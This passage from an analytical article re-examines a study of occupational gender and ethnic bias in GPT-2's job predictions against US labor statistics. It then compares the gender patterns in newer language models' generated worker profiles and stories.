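This constant guess also has its lowest error for Asian women. Their real share of a job is rarely far from 3.1%, so the guess is usually close, while for White women it is off by more than 30 percentage points in several jobs. A predictor with no information about jobs would therefore look far more accurate for Asian women than for White women.

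A fairer measure divides GPT-2's squared error by that of the constant guess:

relative error = Σ(predicted share − real share)² ÷ Σ(workforce share − real share)²

A value of 0 means perfect predictions, 1 means GPT-2 is no better than the constant guess, and above 1 means it is worse. The real shares come from the 2019 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which Kirk and colleagues also used. The results below are calculated from that table and the paper's published gaps for the same 29 jobs as before, and they are approximate because the paper rounds the gaps.

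| Ethnic group | GPT-2's error, women | Constant guess's error, women | Relative error, women | Relative error, women and men combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| Black | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Hispanic | 0.0054 | 0.0075 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| White | 0.0170 | 0.0542 | 0.31 | 5.5 |

Compared with guessing the same percentage for every job, GPT-2 reduces the error by about 69% for White women and not at all for Asian women. The published error for Asian women is very low, at 0.0004, but guessing 3.1% for every job does at least as well.

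The results differ again in the last column, which adds women and men together before comparing. It therefore measures only how well GPT-2 predicts each ethnic group's share of the workers in each job. On this measure, GPT-2 doesn't beat the constant guess for any group, and it does worst for White workers.

The good result for White women therefore comes from gender. GPT-2 associates secretaries mostly with women and plumbers mostly with men, which is enough to predict much of the variation in White women's shares. Little of this accuracy remains when gender is removed. This fits with the jobs it predicts most often, which are nearly the same for every ethnic group. If a model gives all groups similar jobs, rescaling will leave each group close to its workforce share in every job, which is the constant guess with some noise added.

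The claim that GPT-2 is less accurate about White workers is partly true, though the published errors are poor evidence for it. The real White share varies little between jobs, from 62% of barbers to 90% of writers, so guessing 77.7% for every job typically misses by about 8 points. GPT-2 typically misses by about 19 points. It predicts that White workers make up 103% of barbers, compared with 62% in reality, and 55% of salespeople, compared with 80%.

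The missing step in the rescaling explains part of the difference. If each job's predicted shares had to add up to the benchmark's total, the relative error for White workers would fall from 5.5 to about 2.4, and the error would be about 0.8 for Black workers, 1.1 for Hispanic workers and 1.25 for Asian workers. GPT-2 would then do slightly better than the constant guess for Black workers, which is the only support here for the idea that it predicts them especially well. There is no such support for Asian workers. GPT-2 puts them at 6% of doctors and 9% of computer programmers, while the real figures are 18% and 22%.

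### Which jobs the comparison includes

These errors also depend on which jobs Kirk and colleagues compared. They took the 50 jobs GPT-2 mentioned most often and matched 44 of them to US data. They found no match for clerk, technician, consultant, contractor, prostitute or translator. "Clerk", for example, could have meant any of 25 jobs in finance, law and hospitality. An earlier version of the paper, *How True is GPT-2?* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), reports 41 matches, the number left after removing the gendered titles waiter, waitress and salesman.

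The appendix chart also leaves out these three titles. The US data has one category for waiters and waitresses, so Kirk and colleagues matched "waitress" to the women in it and "waiter" to the men. This matching makes it impossible to test whether GPT-2 predicts the right share of women. As a result, "waitress", the job GPT-2 predicts most often for women, isn't among the 32 jobs used to calculate the published errors.

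Merging similar titles causes another problem. Kirk and colleagues averaged GPT-2's predictions for maid, housekeeper and cleaner to match them to one US category. If this was a simple average, it gave rare titles as much weight as common ones. Suppose a model's predictions include 900 maids, 95% of them women, and 100 cleaners, 50% of them women. Women make up 90.5% of the group, but the average of the two percentages is 72.5%.

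For "teacher", they added up four US categories but left out secondary school teachers. Women make up about 75% of the four categories combined and would make up about 72% if secondary school teachers were included. This small difference moves teaching across the 75% line the paper uses to define a female-dominated job.

All 32 jobs count equally in the average, regardless of how many people work in them. In 2019, 62,000 people worked as models, demonstrators and product promoters, while 19 million worked in management occupations.

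The more serious problem is that the list of jobs was based on GPT-2's own output. A job that GPT-2 rarely mentions can't add to its measured error, even if it should have mentioned that job far more often for some group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Asian workers made up 37.7% of software developers in 2019 and 59.2% of miscellaneous personal appearance workers, such as manicurists. Black workers made up 37.2% of nursing, psychiatric and home health aides. The comparison includes none of these jobs, although Asian or Black workers' shares of them are among the furthest from their shares of the workforce.

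Adding just one of these jobs could change the result. If the share of women was the same in every ethnic group, Asian women made up about 51% of miscellaneous personal appearance workers. If GPT-2 had predicted 3.1% for this job, which is Asian women's share of the overall workforce, the mean squared error for Asian women would have been about 0.007 instead of 0.0004. That is higher than the published error for Hispanic women.

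It is also unclear how the researchers generated the completions. The earlier version of the paper reports a top-k of 3, meaning that GPT-2 chose each token from only the three most likely, while the later version reports the default of 50. Both versions give the same Gini coefficients, so one description is probably wrong. A top-k of 3 would remove many unusual combinations of person and job, which might partly explain, for example, why GPT-2 predicted almost no female plumbers from any of the four ethnic groups.

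### The share of women in each ethnic group

The benchmark also has problems, because Kirk and colleagues had to estimate each gender-ethnicity pair's real share of a job by multiplying two published percentages. For example, 81.9% of social workers were women and 23.0% were Black, so they estimated that 18.8% were Black women. That estimate is correct only if women make up the same share of Black social workers as of all social workers.

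In the workforce as a whole, women's share of workers differs by race. In 2019, women were 46.0% of White workers, 47.4% of Asian workers and 52.8% of Black workers, calculated from the employment counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. Kirk and colleagues used 47% for all three groups.

The assumption causes little error for Asian and White workers, but among Black workers it treats men as the larger group when women are. The rescaling factors should have been about 0.52 for Black women and 0.46 for Black men, but the paper uses 0.46 for women and 0.52 for men. This makes its predictions about 11% too low for Black women in every job and about 12% too high for Black men.

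These totals don't prove that the assumption fails within particular jobs. Black workers could include more women because they more often work in fields such as healthcare support, where most workers of any race are women. A rough test is to divide the workforce into 22 broad fields and assume that women make up the same share of Black workers as of all workers in each field. Women would then be 49.5% of Black workers overall. The real figure is more than 3 points higher, so in at least some fields Black workers are more likely than their colleagues to be women. The mix of jobs within each field might explain part of that difference.

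The Bureau of Labor Statistics table of broad families of work is not detailed enough to identify the individual jobs where the assumption fails. Census Reporter's *Table B24010I*, which gives Census data for Hispanic workers, also uses groups such as "computer and mathematical occupations" instead of single jobs.

Even without such data, the published percentages limit how much the assumption could matter. Of all social workers, 23.0% were Black and 18.1% were men. Black women could therefore have made up anywhere from 4.9% of social workers, if all the men were Black, to 23.0%, if none were. GPT-2's prediction of about 10.6% falls within this range. The paper counts it as 8 points too low, but the published percentages don't rule out that it is too high.

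The possible range is much narrower for Hispanic women among maids. Women made up 89.0% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and Hispanic people made up 49.2%, so Hispanic women must have made up between 38.2% and 49.2%. GPT-2's figure of about 10% was therefore at least 28 points too low.

### Counting Hispanic workers twice

Because of this double counting, the benchmark's four ethnic shares add up to 114.1% of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 89% of Hispanic people in the labor force were White, 5% were Black and 1% were Asian. Almost all the double counting therefore affects the White group.

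GPT-2 may not use "White" and "Hispanic" the way the benchmark does. Writers usually use the two words for different people. If GPT-2 learned that usage, its predictions for White women are about non-Hispanic White women, but the benchmark compares them with a much larger group that also includes White Hispanic women.

Maids are again the clearest case. In the benchmark, White women are about 64% of maids, and GPT-2's prediction of 36% is 28 points too low. But nearly half of maids are Hispanic. If 89% of Hispanic maids are White, the same share as among Hispanic workers overall, then non-Hispanic White women make up only about 25% of maids. GPT-2's prediction also falls, because the rescaling factor should be smaller for a smaller group. The new prediction is about 29%, which is about 4 points too high.

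Making the same correction in all 29 jobs lowers the error for White women from 0.017 to about 0.012, which suggests that double counting accounts for roughly a quarter of the error. This is only an estimate, since the proportion of Hispanic workers who are White probably varies from job to job. The remaining error is still almost thirty times the error for Asian women.

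## How does the under-prediction of women in female-dominated jobs appear within each ethnic group?

In all four ethnic groups, GPT-2 underpredicts the share of secretaries, receptionists, maids and teachers who are women, and slightly underpredicts it for nurses. The largest gap for any group of women is 34 points, for Hispanic women among maids and cleaners. Most of that gap arises because GPT-2 underpredicts the Hispanic share of that job, men and women combined.

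Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2 underestimates the share of women by an average of 6.5 percentage points in jobs where more than 75% of real workers are women, and overestimates it by 8.7 points in jobs where fewer than 25% are. They describe this as a pull toward gender parity, though it is fairly weak. A model that guessed 47% women for every job, the share in the whole workforce, would be about 40 points too low in the female-dominated jobs and 34 points too high in the male-dominated ones.

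The paper lists five exceptions. GPT-2 over-predicts women among social workers and models, and under-predicts them among couriers, bus drivers and photographers. Only social workers (81.9% women) and couriers (20.7%) fall within the two cut-offs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 73.3% of models, 49.3% of photographers and 45.3% of bus drivers in 2019. The appendix lists models among the jobs where GPT-2 predicts too few women, which contradicts both the main text and the appendix's chart by ethnicity.

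### Women in the seven female-dominated jobs

That chart covers 32 jobs, seven of them female-dominated. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between GPT-2's figure for each group of women and that group's estimated real share of all workers in the job.

| Job | Asian women | Black women | Hispanic women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babysitter | −3.1 | −3.8 | +2.8 | +25 |
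| Secretary or assistant | +0.8 | 0.0 | −4.5 | −11 |
| Receptionist | +0.1 | −7.7 | −1.6 | −21 |
| Cleaner, housekeeper or maid | +1.7 | −6.8 | −34 | −28 |
| Nurse | −4.0 | −1.3 | +10 | −0.3 |
| Social worker | +2.6 | −8.2 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| Teacher | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.1 | −4.9 |

The gaps for Asian women average close to zero. GPT-2 under-predicts Black women most consistently, with clear shortfalls in five jobs. The average gap for Hispanic women is negative only because of maids; without that job, it would be about +2 points. White women have large gaps in both directions. GPT-2 predicts that they make up 96% of babysitters, compared with an actual 71%, but only 47% of receptionists, compared with an actual 68%.

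These numbers mix two errors, because GPT-2 can under-predict a group of women in a job by predicting too few women or too few people of their ethnicity. It predicts about half the correct share of nurses for both Asian women and Asian men. For secretaries, it predicts exactly the correct share of Black women but more than three times the correct share of Black men.

Women's share of the predicted workers in each ethnic group isolates the gender error. The percentages below come from the chart's gaps and the 2019 workforce data. The "real" column gives women's share of all workers in the job, which Kirk and colleagues assume is the same in every ethnic group.

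| Job | Real | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babysitter | 93 | none predicted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Secretary or assistant | 93 | 72 | 79 | 64 | 59 |
| Receptionist | 89 | 71 | 74 | 67 | 78 |
| Cleaner, housekeeper or maid | 89 | 61 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Nurse | 89 | 88 | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Social worker | 82 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 100 |
| Teacher | 75 | 69 | 74 | 68 | 66 |

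The pattern is now much more even, with women's predicted share too low for every ethnic group in five of the seven jobs. The gaps for nurses and Black teachers are small, however. The average shortfall is largest for Hispanic workers (13 points), followed by Asian (9), White (7) and Black workers (5). Social workers are an exception in every group except Hispanic workers. Babysitters are also an exception, though the paper doesn't mention this. GPT-2 predicted no male babysitters from any ethnic group and no Asian babysitters of either gender, so the babysitter figures may be based on very few completions.

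### Men and male-dominated jobs

GPT-2 over-predicts men's share of most female-dominated jobs. It would do this if it moved every job toward gender parity, but it would then also under-predict men's share of male-dominated jobs. The largest over-prediction is for White men, whose predicted share of secretaries is 42 percentage points too high. The predicted share of Hispanic men among receptionists is 6.6 points too high, and that of Asian men among cleaners, housekeepers and maids is 3 points too high.

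In the twelve jobs with fewer than 25% women, the predicted share is clearly too low only for Hispanic men, by an average of 11 points. It is 26 points too low for construction workers, 25 for plumbers, 24 for carpenters and 12 for mechanics. The average gap is close to zero for Black and Asian men, although Black men's predicted share of taxi drivers is 15 points too low. White men's predicted share is too high by an average of 11 points, with gaps of 41 points for barbers and 35 for computer programmers.

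Kirk and colleagues interpret the low figures for Hispanic men as GPT-2 correcting for a gender imbalance. Its predictions for plumbers make this doubtful. GPT-2 assigned Hispanic people about 1% of plumbing jobs, compared with 27% in reality, but it predicted no female plumbers from any ethnic group, so the missing share did not go to women.

Women's share within each ethnic group also gives little support to the 8.7-point result. GPT-2 predicts too many women among carpenters (22% to 30% across groups, against 2.8% in reality) and chefs (38% to 42%, against 22%), but too few among security guards (12% to 16%, against 21.5%) and computer programmers (almost none, against 20.3%). Averaged over the twelve jobs, women's share is about 6 points too high for Hispanic workers, 2 points too high for Asian workers and roughly right for Black and White workers. So when the prompt names an ethnicity,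 GPT-2 mostly stops over-predicting women in men's jobs but still under-predicts them in women's jobs.

### Hispanic women and cleaning jobs

Kirk and colleagues' method puts Hispanic women at 43.8% of real maids and housekeeping cleaners, but they make up only 9.8% of those GPT-2 predicts, which is 34 points too low. Yet GPT-2 predicts this job in 7% of its completions for Hispanic women, which is more than the roughly 5% of employed Hispanic women who do this work.

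The explanation lies in its predictions for other women:

| Group | Called maids by GPT-2 (%) | Real maids and housekeeping cleaners, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 11 | 1.1 |
| Black women | 7 | 2.5 |
| Hispanic women | 7 | 5.0 |
| White women | 7 | 1.6 |

A Hispanic woman is about three times as likely as a White woman to do this job in reality, but equally likely in GPT-2. The model predicts the job too often for everyone, and least excessively for Hispanic women. Weighting each rate by the group's share of the workforce gives Hispanic women's share of all the predicted female maids:

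(7 × 8.3) ÷ (11 × 3.1 + 7 × 5.8 + 7 × 8.3 + 7 × 36.5) = 0.15

The same calculation with the real rates gives 0.34. GPT-2 therefore predicts less than half of Hispanic women's real share of female maids, while slightly overestimating how many Hispanic women are maids.

The 34-point gap also includes a gender error, because GPT-2 predicts too many male cleaners and housekeepers. The two parts can be separated by writing Hispanic women's share of the job as a product:

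- Real: 49.2% Hispanic × 89.0% women = 43.8%
- GPT-2: 15.5% Hispanic × 63.0% women = 9.8%

If GPT-2 had only the ethnicity wrong, its figure would be 13.8% (15.5% × 89.0%), or 30 points too low. If it had only the gender wrong, the figure would be 31.0% (49.2% × 63.0%), or 13 points too low. These add up to more than the total gap of 34 points because the errors overlap. Splitting the overlap evenly assigns about 26 points to ethnicity and 8 to gender. Some of the ethnicity part arises because GPT-2's predictions were not fully rescaled. Correcting this would reduce the total gap to about 28 points, with 18 due to ethnicity and 10 to gender.

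The gap for Hispanic women arises mainly because GPT-2 doesn't reproduce the ethnic segregation among cleaners. Before rescaling, 22% of its predicted cleaners, housekeepers and maids were Asian women, 19% were Black women, 15% were Hispanic women and 12% were White women. The model associates the work with women in general, and most of all with Asian women.

GPT-2's figure is also low compared with survey data that do combine gender and ethnicity, though these data cover a narrower job, house cleaners who are domestic workers. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Women make up the vast majority of domestic workers*, which uses survey data from 2017 to 2019, 95.5% of these house cleaners are women. The institute also reports that 61.5% of these women are Hispanic, so Hispanic women are about 59% of the house cleaners.

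### How selecting the jobs affects the average

Because of regression to the mean, any imprecise model will tend to under-predict women in jobs selected for having many women. If the real share is 93%, a prediction can be at most 7 points too high but up to 93 points too low. Errors will therefore lower the average prediction even if the model has no tendency toward parity.

A simple check is to select the jobs by GPT-2's predictions instead. The table compares the average error in women's share, in percentage points, under the two methods.

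| Ethnic group | Jobs with over 75% women in reality | Jobs with over 75% women in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | −9 | +12 |
| Black | −5 | +5 |
| Hispanic | −13 | +14 |
| White | −7 | +8 |

When jobs are selected by GPT-2's predictions instead of their real shares of women, the sign of the error changes for all four groups. GPT-2 usually exaggerates women's share in the jobs it predicts are female-dominated. The right-hand column covers only three to five jobs per group, so its exact values are unreliable, but the reversal shows that the average under-prediction is poor evidence that GPT-2's predictions are generally too close to parity. The published −6.5 is poor evidence for the same reason, since Kirk and colleagues also selected jobs by their real shares.

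GPT-2 under-predicts women among secretaries, receptionists and maids in four separate sets of completions. Random errors would not affect the same jobs so consistently, so regression to the mean doesn't explain all of the under-prediction.

### Sampling settings

Random sampling could make women's and men's jobs look more alike, but probably not at the settings Kirk and colleagues report. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "nurse" is eight times as likely after "woman" as after "man", a temperature of 2 would reduce that ratio to about 2.8 (the square root of 8), ignoring the rescaling. The default temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The default top-k of 50 removes unlikely words, which should make rare combinations such as male receptionists even rarer.

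The sample is also far too large for chance to produce a 22-point error in women's share. Receptionist makes up 7% of the jobs predicted for Hispanic women, which is more than 400 completions.

Other research confirms that settings affect differences between groups, although it measures the tone and wording of text, not jobs. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022), these differences shrink as temperature, top-k or the similar setting top-p rises. For example, raising GPT-2's temperature increased the share of disrespectful text from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, which cut the gap from 11 points to about 5. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports especially large differences between groups when the model always picks the most likely token. But in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*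 (2021), that method scored as less biased than random sampling on several measures. None of these studies shows that the default settings caused GPT-2's errors about jobs.

### Whether texts over-report exceptions

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the training text contains too many "exceptional cases". Writers may be more likely to mention that a nurse is a man, or that a plumber is a woman, because it is surprising. A model trained on such text would predict too many male nurses and female plumbers.

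Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested a version of this idea. The title refers to an earlier finding that people rarely call a banana yellow but nearly always mention the color of a blue one. Ju and colleagues searched about 119 billion words of Reddit comments and 3 billion words of Wikipedia for 37 occupations, and counted how often words such as "male" or "female" described them. They compared these counts with how unequal each occupation is, measured as:

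genderedness = 1 − H(gender | job)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Genderedness is 0 for a job split evenly between women and men and 1 for a job done by only one gender. If writers mainly pointed out exceptions, they should mention gender more often for jobs with a very uneven gender split. The correlation between genderedness and how often writers mentioned gender was very weak, at 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia.

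Gender was mentioned more often in jobs with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.49 on Reddit. Mentions of "male" became more common as women's share rose (0.42), which fits the idea that text over-reports male nurses. But mentions of "female" also became more common (0.50), whereas the same idea predicts more of them in jobs with few women, such as plumbing. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the method would miss a sentence such as "she works as a plumber".

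Results for images are similarly mixed. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compares women's share of pictures on four media platforms with labor statistics. On Wikipedia, women were under-represented among nurses by 18 percentage points and librarians by 55, but also among computer programmers and civil engineers by 12 points each. This seems to reflect a general shortage of women rather than a focus on women and men in atypical jobs. The New York Times came closer to the predicted pattern, with too few female nurses and librarians and too many female civil engineers, but it also showed too few female programmers.

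Kirk and colleagues prompted GPT-2 equally often about women and men, so its errors depend on how each gender's mentions in the training text are divided among jobs. A general shortage of women in that text would not by itself explain the errors.

### Gendered words and merged titles

The comparison leaves out waitresses and waiters, whose job titles already indicate their gender. If the two are combined, women make up 58% of GPT-2's predicted waiting staff for Asian workers, 70% for Black workers, 67% for Hispanic workers and 72% for White workers. GPT-2 is close to the real figure of 71.3% for every group except Asian workers, and the combined job falls just below the 75% cut-off for female-dominated jobs. Leaving it out therefore didn't create the under-prediction in those jobs.

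Merging job titles probably contributed to the under-prediction. Kirk and colleagues combined "secretary" with "assistant", and "maid" with "cleaner" and "housekeeper". In another of their charts, which ranks jobs by the share of women in GPT-2's predictions, assistant, cleaner and housekeeper rank below secretary and maid. "Assistant" can also refer to many jobs outside the US category of secretaries and administrative assistants. Two of the largest shortfalls are therefore in categories that mix a strongly female title with more balanced ones.

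Receptionist is a better test because it is a single job title with a close match in the US data. GPT-2 still underestimates the share of women among receptionists by 11 to 23 percentage points in every ethnic group. For nurse, which is also a single title, the error is at most 7 points.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Women's share of all secretaries or nurses comes directly from the workforce survey, so the overall under-prediction doesn't depend on any assumption about ethnicity. The results for each ethnic group do depend on such an assumption, because the real share of women in these jobs could differ between groups.

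For White workers, the possible difference is small. Men were 6.8% of secretaries in 2019, so even if all of them had been White, women would have been 92% of White secretaries, far above the 59% that GPT-2 predicted. The same reasoning gives minimums of 86% for receptionists, 85% for maids and 70% for teachers, all higher than GPT-2's predictions. Women must have made up at least 78% of Hispanic maids, compared with the 63% that GPT-2 predicted.

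The published percentages don't give the exact size of the error for Asian and Black workers. Asian people were only 3.5% of secretaries, so in principle most Asian secretaries could have been men, though that is very unlikely.

The rescaling also assumes that women are 47% of workers in every ethnic group. In the last quarter of 2018, they were about 43% of employed Hispanic people, according to *Employed Hispanic or Latino workers by sex, occupation, class of worker*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics table. Using 43% would lower GPT-2's predicted share of women among Hispanic maids from 63% to about 60%. Women are the majority of Black workers, so the same correction would raise the share for Black maids from 70% to about 74%. The under-prediction would grow slightly for Hispanic workers and shrink for Black workers.

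### Why women can still be confined to a few jobs

GPT-2 predicts a narrower range of jobs for women than for men, yet it also understates gender segregation within jobs. Both can be true because a job's gender balance doesn't depend on how many people the model puts in it. White workers are an example. The figures are percentages, and those for real women and men are estimates.

| Job | White women, GPT-2 | White women, real | White men, GPT-2 | White men, real | Women's share, GPT-2 | Women's share, real |
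|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting tables | 17 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.7 | 72 | 71 |
| Nurse | 11 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 87 | 89 |

GPT-2 predicts nursing for White women at almost three times the real rate. It predicts nursing for White men at more than three times the real rate, so women's predicted share of White nurses is slightly too low. It predicts waiting tables at about nine times the real rate for both groups, so women's predicted share of that job is nearly right. The two jobs together make up 28% of the predictions for White women, but less than 6% of real White women hold them.

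This also limits the claim that GPT-2 predicts less occupational segregation than exists in reality. A standard measure of segregation, the index of dissimilarity, takes the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men who hold each job, adds up these differences and halves the total. For nurses, the difference is 9.6 points in GPT-2 and 3.4 in reality, and for waiting tables it is 11 points in GPT-2 and 1.2 in reality. Kirk and colleagues didn't calculate the index, but in these two jobs GPT-2 separates women from men much more than the real labor market does, even though it gets the gender balance of each job almost right.

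## Do newer models repeat these errors?

Newer models mostly make different errors. GPT-2 predicted too few women in most female-dominated jobs, while the newer models tested so far predict too many and often assign one gender to nearly every worker in a job. They also exaggerate some ethnic patterns that GPT-2 missed, such as the large share of housekeepers who are Hispanic. But as with GPT-2, the error is largest for White workers when measured in percentage points, and largest for a different group under other measures.

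### One gender for nearly every worker

Van der Linden and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, which come from two US companies, a Chinese one and a French one. They prompted each model to "Generate a profile for: [job] in the United States" with seven fields, including name, gender, ethnicity and a short biography. They sent every request separately, so a model could not adjust a profile to balance earlier ones. For each of 41 jobs, they collected 10,000 profiles per model, except for DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000 per job. They report a total of more than 1.5 million profiles, although these sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million. They compared the profiles with data from the 2023 Current Population Survey (CPS).

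In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 was almost as uniform, with more than 90% of workers sharing a gender in 31 of the 41 jobs. Gemini varied more, but more than 90% of its workers still shared a gender in 20 jobs.

This uniformity is enough to reverse GPT-2's error in female-dominated jobs. If 87% of real nurses are women and a model presents every nurse as a woman, it overstates women's share by 13 percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues found women over-represented among nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and housekeepers.

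Regression to the mean, which weakened GPT-2's result, can't explain this one, because it would make a model under-predict women in these jobs.

A model that gives one gender to a whole job can pick the wrong one, which makes the error very large. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model (16%), most of the generated workers had the opposite gender from most real workers. In 20 of those 27, the job is mostly male but the model generated mostly women. All four models did this for chefs. Women make up 23% of real chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the generated ones. Three of the four models also did it for chemists (36% women in reality) and doctors (46%).

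Gemini had the most reversals, with ten. In its output, 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers were women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. GPT-2 made the opposite error for programmers, predicting almost no women in that job.

### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

A model can misstate the share of women in two ways at once. It might add women to every job, or it might make mostly female jobs more female and mostly male jobs more male. Van der Linden and colleagues separated the two by fitting a curve for each model:

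ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × (x − m)

Here *x* is the real share of women in a job, *p* is the share the curve predicts for the model's workers, and *m* is the median real share across the 41 jobs, about 36%. For a job at the median, the last term is zero, so the prediction depends only on α. The uniform shift is that prediction minus 36%. The steepness, β, measures exaggeration, because a steep curve moves quickly from almost no women to almost all women.

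For the four models together, α is −0.85, which converts to a predicted share of 30%, so the shift is −6 points. The next table applies the published α and β to jobs with different real shares of women. All figures are percentages.

| Women in the workforce | All four models | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 36 | 30 | 47 | 28 |
| 50 | 73 | 88 | 51 |
| 80 | 99 | 100 | 89 |
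| 90 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The combined curve has a flattened S shape. It is below the real share of women in male-dominated jobs, rises steeply through the middle and is above the real share in female-dominated jobs. GPT-2, on average, overestimated the share of women in male-dominated jobs and underestimated it in female-dominated ones.

Exaggeration has to be judged by the curve's steepness, β, because this formula always produces an S shape. Near the median job, a curve that tracked the real shares would have a β of about 4.3. The combined value is 13.3, and GPT-4's is 14.9. Gemini's is 6.8, or 4.7 with ordinary regression, so Gemini may barely exaggerate the overall pattern, even though it is badly wrong about engineers and software developers.

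### Why the shifts for women have opposite signs

The combined shift of −6.1 points suggests that the models predict too few women, but three of the four models have positive shifts when analyzed alone. Van der Linden and colleagues don't explain this contradiction, though their appendix contains a likely reason.

The main results use robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs with an unusually strong influence on the curve. The appendix also gives coefficients from ordinary regression, which counts every job equally. The last column below shows the ordinary regression coefficients converted into percentage points.

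| Model | Published shift (robust regression) | Shift with ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +11 |
| Mistral | +6.9 | +10 |
| DeepSeek | +9.1 | +10 |
| Gemini | −7.6 | +1 |
| All four together | −6.1 | not published |

Gemini is the only model whose shift changes sign, from positive in ordinary regression to negative in robust regression. It also has the most reversals, including engineers and software developers, where it over-predicts women by more than 60 points. Robust regression probably treats such jobs as outliers and gives them less weight, so the curve follows the jobs where Gemini predicts fewer women. The combined analysis also uses robust regression and probably discounts the reversed jobs in the same way. The four models' ordinary coefficients average to a shift of about +8 points, so an ordinary regression on all four together would probably also give a positive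 shift.

The reference point also matters. The shift applies to a job with 36% women, where the combined curve is too low. The curve crosses the line of perfect accuracy at about 39% women, and for a job with 50% women it is 23 points too high.

The published significance tests compare the model's predicted share in the median job with 50%, but the relevant comparison is with the real 36%. When tested against 36% with the ordinary standard errors, none of the four shifts differs clearly from zero, though GPT-4's comes very close. The standard errors from robust regression are far smaller (0.006 for GPT-4, compared with 0.226), which is hard to justify for a sample of 41 jobs.

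The −6.1 is therefore poor evidence that newer models predict too few women. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves report that women are modestly over-represented in a simple average of the errors over all jobs. The exaggeration is better supported, because it appears in the raw counts of jobs with only one gender.

### More women, in a familiar order

The tilt toward women is even stronger in stories. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote story openings about characters with given jobs, 75 per model for each of 106 jobs. Software inferred each character's gender from the name, and it was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers labeled by hand.

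Between about 65% and just over 80% of the characters were women, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 jobs, while at least 80% were men in only five.

Chen and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of jobs with one from US workforce data and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows the average gap between the model's share of women and the workforce share.

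| Model | Kendall's tau with workforce data | Kendall's tau with human ratings | Average error in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 | +20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | +14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.61 | 0.69 | +28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 | +17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.67 | +22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | +19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.64 | +23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | +29 |
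| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | +18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | +20 |

All ten models put too many women in the average job, but their rankings of jobs by share of women still agree fairly well with the workforce, because adding women to every job doesn't change the order. Their average tau against the workforce is 0.56, which means that a model puts about 78% of job pairs in the right order. GPT-2's tau for women was 0.63, though on a different and shorter list of jobs, so there is no sign that newer models rank jobs better. Size doesn't seem to help either, since the smallest Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, is the closest to the workforce on both measures.

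Every model's predictions match the human ratings more closely than the workforce data, by 0.08 on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes more than real employment. But the comparison favors the ratings, because people rated "writer" and "author" separately and the prompts also used separate titles, while the workforce data has a single category for both. Distinguishing between the two titles can therefore improve a model's match with the ratings but not with the workforce data. It is unclear how much of the 0.08 this explains, and for GPT-4o the whole difference is only 0.03.

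On average, people in the 2003 study also thought jobs were about 5 points more male than they are. So the models rank jobs from less to more female as people do, but differ from people in their estimates of how many women do them.

These results partly conflict with the S-shaped curve, which shows too few women in male-dominated jobs. A newer study, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), suggests where each pattern applies. It tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers gave the model a job and a level of education, asked for a story about the person, and used a second model to identify the person's gender. The 15 jobs ranged from carpenter to secretary.

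OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to 2025 workforce data in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Carpenters and mechanics in its output were still overwhelmingly male, and the odds that the person was a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Similarly, Van der Linden and colleagues found that men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, and women among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists.

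An audit's overall result therefore depends on which jobs it includes. One with many manual trades will find more exaggeration, while one with many professions will find more women than expected. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 jobs partly by how OLMo 3 had treated them in a trial run, which could inflate the tilt toward women. However, the untuned version of the model gave nearly all of the trial's 84 jobs a higher share of women than the workforce data.

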